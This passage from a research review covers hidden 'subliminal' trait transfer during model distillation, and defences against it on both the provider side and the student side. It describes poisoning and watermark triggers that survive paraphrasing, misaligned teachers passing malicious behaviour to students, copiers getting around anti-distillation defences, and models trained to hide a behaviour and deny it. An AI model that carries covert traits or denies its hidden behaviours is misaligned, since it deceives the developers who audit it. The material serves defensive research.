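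The disagreement is partly about how many queries a test should allow the copier. Libon and colleagues point out that a defence which causes wrong answers makes honest customers retry too, so a fair test should give the copier at least as many attempts as an honest customer would need. By this standard, the more a defence degrades the teacher, the more queries the copier should get. Ngo and Chattopadhyay use a less demanding standard and present their method as a deterrent that raises the copier's costs. Having to pay for twice as many queries might deter some copiers, but probably not a well-funded company.

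*The Distillation Game* (2026) also reports that antidistillation sampling loses much of its advantage against students that adapt to it. Trace rewriting has held up better so far. When Ma and colleagues paraphrased the rewritten traces, or gave more weight to their most informative steps, the students did even worse. But Ma and colleagues designed the defence themselves, and these were only two attempts to get around it.

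Later training can also undo the damage. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) followed distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for correct answers to practice problems. Students of a teacher with weak or moderate antidistillation sampling then performed almost as well as students of an undefended teacher. The gap lasted only at a strength that cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, leaving little worth copying. The experiments used small models on mathematics, but companies commonly use reinforcement learning after distillation, so tests that omit it will tend to overstate the protection.

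### Would any of this stop a hidden trait?

No published experiment seems to have trained a student on anti-distilled outputs and then measured a hidden trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reviews the existing defences against subliminal learning, and none of them is an anti-distillation method.

A fall in the student's task accuracy can't replace a measurement of trait transfer. Number lists teach a student nothing useful, yet they can transmit a preference for owls, so trait transfer doesn't depend on useful learning. Bad reasoning traces could likewise make a student worse at algebra without weakening its preference for owls. Poor task performance could even hide a trait if the student could no longer name an animal when asked.

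Ma and colleagues have some evidence that a student can lose skill and keep an inherited behaviour. In another experiment, they planted a secret association between a trigger and a target phrase in 10% of the teacher's traces, so that the provider could later recognise a copy. They then tried to remove it, as a copier might, by filtering the text, paraphrasing it or using a special distillation method. All three attempts lowered the student's accuracy on maths problems, but the association remained detectable, and paraphrasing made it easier to detect. The association appeared openly in the text, so this wasn't subliminal learning.

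Antidistillation sampling may not prevent trait transfer, because the Δ in its formula depends on the proxy and the preceding text but not on the teacher's trait. In the five-token example, the love of owls adds 0.7 to the logit of 906, which doubles its odds against 412. Antidistillation sampling at τ = 1 would add the same λΔ to the logits of the neutral teacher and the owl teacher, so after the same preceding text their odds would still differ by a factor of two. The student would receive the trait's signal along with a second signal that harms its mathematics. The second signal might interfere with the first, but nothing in the method makes them cancel.

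A copier's countermeasures could make trait transfer more likely. If the copier discards broken traces and queries the teacher again, the training text becomes closer to the teacher's ordinary output, including the trait. Reinforcement learning on maths problems then restores the student's skill but neither rewards nor penalises a trait such as liking owls, so the student could recover the skill and still have the trait.

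The other methods probably differ in their effect on traits, although this too is inference. Li and colleagues trained DOGe's output layer on text the original teacher wrote, and nothing in that training discourages a trait. Deleting a few sentences leaves the teacher's other tokens in place. Rewriting looks more promising, because a different model chooses the final words, and signals in number lists seldom transfer between different models. However, the data-poisoning attack by Draganov and colleagues still worked after paraphrasing, and the rewriting model may pass on traits of its own.

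Steering the teacher's style could create a new trait in the student, since Blank and colleagues found that students learn a steered teacher's vector. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's method switches among four styles, so a copier's student might learn a blend of the four vectors. If one of those vectors also affected behaviour outside the reasoning, the defence would transmit a trait that the unsteered teacher lacks.

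### Replacing the harm term with a trait term

Savani and colleagues note that ℓ can measure any capability the provider wants to influence. An untested extension would set ℓ to the proxy's loss on the answer "owl" to questions about its favourite animal. Raising that loss makes the answer less likely, so the same formula would give more probability to tokens that weaken the preference, with little effect on mathematics. In the five-token example, a λΔ of −0.7 on 906 and zero elsewhere would restore the neutral teacher's probabilities exactly. A stronger correction might give the student an aversion to owls instead.

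*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) changed the target in this way. It replaced the harm term with one that makes a student favour a secret list of tokens, so that the provider can recognise a copy. The method worked even when the provider didn't know the student's architecture. Its aim was the opposite of trait blocking, since a fingerprint is useful only if the student inherits it. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) similarly used a visible habit as a mark, ending answers with a follow-up question. Students from three other model families picked up the habit from a Llama teacher, at between 45% and 89% of the teacher's rate. A provider that relies on such marks has a reason to want some traits to transfer.

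Xu and colleagues used a shortcut to avoid compute-heavy gradient calculations, but it would not work for a trait term. It assumes that training on one token doesn't affect the logits of other tokens, but hidden trait transfer depends on those effects. The provider would need to do the full calculation and have three kinds of knowledge.

- **The trait.** Someone has to name it and write questions that reveal it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* offers a possible way round this, by estimating a trait's direction in weight space from several students that share a base and a teacher. The provider could use the opposite of that direction in place of g. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, have already used a calibrated trait direction to limit transfer, but during the student's training and not in the teacher's sampling.
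- **The student's base model.** Harm to mathematics carried over from a Qwen proxy to a Llama student. The link between 906 and owls may not, so the proxy would probably have to share the student's base. A company distilling its own models could arrange that, but one selling answers to strangers could not.
- **Each token's real effect on the trait.** Δ is a form of data attribution, which was unreliable as a filter for hidden traits. A trait term could misjudge tokens in the same way at every position.

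A provider that can name a trait could train it out of the teacher instead. The proposal therefore makes most sense for a trait that the provider wants to keep in one model but not pass on to the next. OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality, with its references to goblins and gremlins, might have been such a case.

### What providers already withhold

The most common protection is to show users less of a model's output. Javaheri and colleagues report that GPT, Claude and Gemini models return summaries of their reasoning instead of the full traces. Libon and colleagues cite OpenAI's developer documentation for the same practice in its o-series models. They also cite Anthropic's documentation on letting users write the start of a response, an option Anthropic removed beginning with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Many providers have also restricted access to token probabilities because these help outsiders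 extract information about a model. Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries do little to stop a determined copier who adds reinforcement learning.

Withholding probabilities may do more against hidden traits than more sophisticated methods, although nobody has tested it for that purpose. An outsider who sees only text has to train on sampled tokens. When the teacher and student have different base models, an animal preference usually transfers much less through sampled tokens than through probabilities. Withholding probabilities helps much less when the two models share a base. That can happen even outside the company, because OpenAI has offered a distillation service that lets customers train one of its models on the outputs of another.

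## Defences aimed at the trait, as a measure of cost

The provider decides whether to withhold probabilities, but a student's developer can change how the student trains. Researchers have tested several such changes on data that carries both a hidden trait and a useful skill, and the results are a benchmark for the general defences. If a penalty during training can remove most of a trait while lowering the mathematics score by about one point, there is little reason to use private fine-tuning, under which the student can learn less than half as much as it otherwise would.

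These methods differ in how much the developer must know about the trait beforehand.

| Method | What it does | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating fewer examples | Trains many times on a small part of the data | Nothing |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the prompts or the answers | Nothing |
| Inoculation prompting | Asks for the trait during training, but not afterwards | The exact trait |
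| Liminal training | Penalizes early drift from the base model | Nothing |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each update that promotes the trait | The trait, with examples to measure it |
| Corridor regularization | Penalizes drift in a measured trait direction | The trait, with prompts and answers that express it |
| Output-row editing | Separates a word from its neighbours in the output layer | That the trait favours a single word, which a scan may find |
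| Unsupervised trait direction | Finds and removes what several students' weight changes have in common | Nothing, but the teacher must supply data for several tasks |

### Reading trait transfer against task gain

Researchers often plot such results with task performance on the horizontal axis and the strength of the trait on the vertical axis. The student starts at the bottom left before training. Without a defence, it moves right as it gains skill and up as it acquires the trait. A good defence leaves the student at the bottom right. A result at the bottom left may be no better than early stopping, so a useful defence has to put the student below the path it would follow undefended.

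Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, compared several defences on one plot of this kind. They wanted to improve a trusted model, usually one too weak to hide misalignment from its developers, by training it on the outputs of a more capable, untrusted model. The student was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the teacher was a Qwen3 model better at mathematics. A system prompt made the teacher prefer owls, wolves or elephants. The training data was 60% ordinary chat and 40% solutions to olympiad problems, and filters removed any answer that mentioned the animal or used related words.

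Before training, the student solved 40% of the test problems and named the teacher's animal about 1% of the time. The table shows the results after training. The last two columns show the change from the untrained student's scores, because the defences had no matched controls.

| Change to the training | Maths accuracy | Names the animal | Maths gain kept | Trait remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
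| None | 77% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Reword only the prompts | 78% | 22% | 103% | 64% |
| Reword the answers in chunks | 73% | 11% | 89% | 30% |
| Reword each answer in one go | 53% | 5% | 35% | 12% |
| Use 1,000 examples 16 times instead of 16,000 once | About the same | 2% | About 100% | 3% |

Rewording each answer in a single pass removed most of the preference, but it may have achieved little more than stopping training early would have. The undefended student named the animal only about 4% of the time when its accuracy had recovered to 40% after an initial dip. The student model reworded the answers itself and often shortened long solutions, which probably removed some of the reasoning it was supposed to learn.

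Repeating a small dataset gave one of the two best trade-offs, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that transfer depends on the number of different examples. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a student which sees the same answers many times memorizes their wording instead of absorbing the hidden signal, but they are unsure how far the result generalizes. When Tang and colleagues trained students on a teacher's probabilities, a few hundred passages used many times transferred nearly as much of a preference as 20,000 did, so repetition may help only with sampled text. It may also suit some skills better than others. About 400 maths solutions were enough here, perhaps because the student mainly had to pick up the teacher's long, self-correcting style of reasoning, but a student that needs thousands of separate facts can't get them from 400 examples.

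The other leading method was inoculation prompting, in which the student trains under a system prompt that asks for the trait and then runs without that prompt. In the five-token example, a student told to love owls would already give 906 a probability of 5.0%, so training on the owl teacher's probabilities would change nothing. The researchers tried an ordinary assistant prompt, meaningless filler text, a love of animals in general, a love of a fictional animal such as Hedwig, the animal's name repeated three times, and a love of the animal itself. Transfer fell as the prompt came closer to naming the preference, while the maths gains hardly changed. Vague prompts did not suppress the trait, so a developer who suspects only "some kind of misalignment" may get little protection. The trait might also return under a prompt like the one used in training, but the tests did not check for this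 because they used only the ordinary assistant prompt.

Rewording the prompts ranked next, as a weaker defence with almost no downside. Mixing in trusted data ranked last. Schrodi and colleagues had weakened transfer by mixing data from two biased teachers, but Prasanna and colleagues thought developers would rarely have several equally capable teachers with unrelated biases, so they replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the teacher's data with the student's own unbiased answers. This reduced the preference and the maths gain together, so it was no better than using the undefended data.

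These figures cover three animals and one pair of models. They also depend on direct one-word questions, which can miss part of a preference.

### Liminal training

A developer who can't name the trait could try to hold back all early changes in the student. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* calls its version of this liminal training. It adds to the ordinary training loss a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities:

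$$L(t) = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda(t)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}})$$

In the main experiments, the weight λ stayed at 1 for the first of three passes over the data and then fell linearly to zero. With LoRA, the developer can get the base model's probabilities by switching off the add-on, without storing a second model, but each training step takes an extra run through the network.

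The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the teacher and student always shared the same base model. Some students trained on number lists and others on worked solutions to GSM8K maths problems. The trait score was the average probability that an answer to one of 50 questions would begin with the teacher's animal. On number lists, ordinary training raised this score by 3.0 percentage points on average and liminal training by 0.2. On maths solutions, the rises were 3.32 and 0.85 points. Maths accuracy rose by 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training, so liminal training kept about 97% of the gain.

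The cases with strong transfer are a better test than the averages. Ordinary training made some animals much less popular, and in the averages this cancels out part of the transferred preference for others. On maths solutions, four of the five models acquired only 0.8 points of the preferences on average, so there was hardly anything to prevent.

| Student and animal | Training data | Trait: ordinary | Trait: liminal | Maths gain: ordinary | Maths gain: liminal |
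|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, eagle | Numbers | +51.2 | +0.1 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, panda | Numbers | +42.5 | −0.7 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-4B, wolf | Maths solutions | +53.6 | +20.2 | +23.4 | +23.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, raven | Maths solutions | +20.3 | +5.2 | +24.0 | +25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, wolf | Maths solutions | +15.0 | +2.5 | +23.8 | +8.5 |

Liminal training almost eliminated the strongest preferences transferred through number lists, where there was no useful skill to lose. With maths solutions, more than a third of Gemma's preference for wolves still transferred, and the Qwen student in the last row lost most of its maths gain, although its results varied widely between runs. Llama-3-8B gained 27.5 points in maths instead of 34.8, even though the trait had risen by less than one point without the defence.

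The timing of the penalty mattered. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 nano solved maths problems in French, and a small Qwen student trained on the solutions. The researchers then asked the student questions in English and counted how often it answered in French.

| Penalty | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Liminal schedule | 5.5% | 51.8% |
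| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |

Applying the penalty only during the first pass kept 91% of the maths gain and nearly all of the protection. French is visible in the data, so it isn't a hidden trait, but the experiment shows that a student can learn maths from the solutions without adopting their style.

The researchers also tried paraphrasing and layer freezing on maths solutions. They paraphrased by replacing the instructions around each problem with one of 5,184 versions written by GPT-5, but many students still acquired the preference. Freezing layers, an idea based on the importance of early layers, only partly reduced transfer, and the students learned less mathematics the more layers were frozen. Liminal training gave the best trade-off of the three. Early stopping, usually near the end of the first pass, did not prevent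 transfer.

Nobody has explained why the method works, and the evidence covers only traits involving animals and French. The researchers also tried to transfer misalignment, but couldn't do so reliably in these models, so they couldn't test whether the penalty stops it.

### Why a fading penalty may only delay the trait

Kitkana and Arora tried liminal training in their digit classifier, but it hardly reduced the transfer. Students classified 48.97% of digits correctly with the penalty and 55.28% without it, so about 86% of the transfer above chance remained. Learning slowed at first, then sped up as the penalty faded.

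Gradient projection worked much better. At each step, it compares the distillation gradient $g_d$ with the trait's own gradient $g_t$. If the two point partly the same way, it removes the overlap:

$$\tilde g_d = g_d - \frac{g_d \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert^2}\,g_t$$

For example, if $g_d$ is (3, 1) and $g_t$ is (0, 2), the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The student still improves at matching the teacher, but to a first approximation the update no longer improves the trait. Accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%, which is chance, while the students matched the teacher's outputs as well as before. The correction had so little effect on distillation because the two gradients were nearly perpendicular. At their average cosine, it gives up less than 0.01% of a step's expected progress on distillation.

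The researchers needed labelled digits to compute $g_t$, however, and having them amounts to knowing the trait and having a test for it. They present projection mainly as a way to establish what causes transfer.

The failure of liminal training in this setting suggests that it could fail in language models too. Once the penalty reaches zero, the student trains on the original loss again, and nothing prevents it from moving toward the trait. The language-model students may have stopped training before they could acquire it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* also describes its trait scores inconsistently. The main text calls them averages over the whole of training, which would understate a late rise, while the appendix calls the same figures results at the end of training. Training the students for several more passes without the penalty would show whether they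 acquire the trait later.

### Keeping a known trait inside a corridor

Corridor regularization also adds a penalty, but only for movement toward a particular trait. Liu and colleagues start with a fixed set of questions, each with some answers that express the trait and some that don't. They measure how system prompts meant to elicit the trait change the base model's probabilities for these answers. They derive weights from the main pattern in those changes and use them to combine the student's log-probabilities into a single number, the drift δ. The drift is zero before training and rises as the student comes to resemble a model with the trait.

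The corridor is a narrow band from −τ to τ, set from the ordinary variation between questions in the base model. The penalty is

$$0.05\left[\max(0,\ \delta-\tau)^2 + \max(0,\ -\tau-\delta)^2\right]$$

With τ = 0.5, a drift of 0.3 adds nothing to the loss and a drift of 2.5 adds 0.2. The lower limit stops the method from overcorrecting and making the student averse to owls.

In Qwen2.5-7B students of a misaligned teacher, the rate of malicious responses fell from 29.55% with ordinary training to 6.45%, though the result varied considerably among the three training runs. The untrained model gave no malicious responses, so more than a fifth of the effect remained. Animal preferences fell further. The share of answers naming an owl dropped from 30.7% to 1.7%, the share naming a whale from 48.1% to 0.3%, and the share naming a dog from 28.9% to 13.6%, not far above the untrained model's 10.3%.

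Liu and colleagues compared this with a KL penalty that stays constant throughout training.

| Training | Malicious responses | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.55% | – |
| Corridor | 6.45% | 0.0 points |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 20.06% | −3.5 points |
| KL penalty, weight 2 | 9.87% | −8.8 points |
| KL penalty, weight 5 | 3.57% | −12.3 points |

Penalizing one direction evidently reduces task performance less than penalizing every change. But the task was to reproduce the teacher's number lists, so the last column doesn't measure a useful skill. The comparison also leaves out a fading penalty like the one in liminal training. In the animal experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the corridor also lowered task accuracy, by 3.5 to 4.3 points, even though only the owl preference had transferred much.

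Liu and colleagues also tested a method related to gradient projection. Before each update, they predicted the drift it would cause and changed the update just enough to keep the drift inside the corridor. In the four combinations of model and animal where ordinary training clearly transferred a preference, this reduced the preference to between 0.03% and 3.1%. The idea behind projection therefore works in language models, provided someone can write the questions. Both methods monitor only the traits that the questions cover, and a student might also acquire a trait in a way that the questions don't detect.

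### Repairing the output layer

A developer can also try to remove a trait after training with output-row editing, which Madl used to block a favourite word in a student built on another base model. Suppose the row for "seven" is (1, 1) and the row for "eight" is (1, 0). Editing changes the row for "seven" to (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the row for "eight", so a change that raises the logit of "eight" no longer raises that of "seven".

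In Madl's tests, the edit left the model's general ability to predict text, and what the student had openly learned, largely intact. It could be useful against commercial bias. When Madl left a company's name out of the loss, the student's probability of producing it still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value.

The developer doesn't have to know the word in advance. Madl released a tool, distill-lint, that compares a student with its base model, looks for words whose probability has risen unusually far, checks whether their neighbours caused the rise, and edits the rows if so. It doesn't need the teacher or any retraining. But it can't find a trait that has no telltale word. For example, none of the four kinds of audit that Madl tried in two model families detected sycophancy, so a clean scan is no evidence that a student isn't sycophantic.

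### Finding a trait that nobody has named

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents STIFLE, a method that tries to find the trait from the weights alone. STIFLE relies on a difference between traits and skills. A teacher that loves owls should push its students toward owls by a similar amount whatever the task, whereas the skills needed vary between tasks such as coding and summarizing news. The paper says that all existing defences require knowledge of the trait, but this overlooks liminal training.

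The developer collects data from one teacher on several tasks and trains a separate copy of the base model on each. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and S is a matrix recording how the changes vary between tasks, the estimated trait direction is

$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

In effect, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose one weight carries the trait and another carries a skill, and training on four tasks changes them by (0.9, 1), (1.1, 3), (1.1, 5) and (0.9, 7). The average change is (1, 4), which is mostly skill. The variances are 0.01 and 5, so dividing gives (100, 0.8), which is almost entirely trait.

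The researchers prove that the estimate is close to the true direction if the trait transfers much more consistently than any skill, and if the tasks are varied enough and don't depend on the trait. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks, including number lists, code, maths, lists of names and news summaries. For each task they evaluated, they estimated the direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the student's weight change. Some strength of subtraction always removed the animal preference without reducing task performance, although they judged the word and number lists only on whether they followed the required format.

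A developer can identify the trait by subtracting much more of the direction than is needed to remove it. At five to eight times the amount that removes it completely, the student began to mention owls in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. This is odd because subtracting more than the full amount reverses the direction, which might be expected to produce an aversion to owls. The result suggests that the direction controls how much the model talks about owls as well as whether it likes them. Task performance had already collapsed by then, so this method can help identify the trait but can't repair the model.

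STIFLE always returns a direction, even if there is no trait to find. A useful habit the teacher shows in every task, such as checking its work, might look the same as a trait, and removing it would make the student worse. The tests covered only animal preferences produced by one system prompt, which are about as consistent as a trait can be. A fault that appears only in certain situations might not meet the first condition.

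Distillation may also help to reveal a trait. In the "incrimination" half of their paper, Prasanna and colleagues used 14 versions of a Llama-70B model, each with a hidden behaviour that it had learned to deny, such as a subtle bias toward Russia's interests. They distilled each one into the original model and questioned the student. Under the most direct of three prompts, the students admitted the behaviour in 65% of answers at the checkpoints where they did so most often, compared with 22% for the teachers. Given three of a student's answers, another model that hadn't been told what to look for identified at least the topic of the behaviour in 78% of trials, compared with 38% for the teachers' answers.

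These students trained on the teacher's 20 likeliest tokens plus one artificial token standing for all the rest. This correction allows top-k truncation with little loss, but it didn't stop the hidden behaviours from transferring between models with a shared base. The rate of admissions fell to 18% when the student was the smaller Llama-8B.

A developer could use what a student reveals about its hidden trait to write an inoculation prompt or a set of corridor questions, but false alarms are a problem. The direct prompt tells the student that it has a special goal, and students without one tend to make one up. Given 50 answers from a student whose teacher had no hidden behaviour, the auditing model reached the correct conclusion, that there was none, in only 18% of trials.
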